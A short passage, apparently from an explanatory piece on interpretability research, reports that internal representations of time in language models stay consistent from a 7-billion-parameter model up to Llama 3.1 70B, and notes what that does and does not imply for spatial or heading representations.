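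Tiblias and colleagues extended their analysis to Llama 3.1 70B and found that the shapes for time were consistent across model sizes. A spatial structure found in a small model could therefore plausibly exist in a larger one. The result is weaker evidence about structures that small models lack, since a larger model that tracks turns reliably may have developed a code for heading that a 7-billion-parameter model did not.
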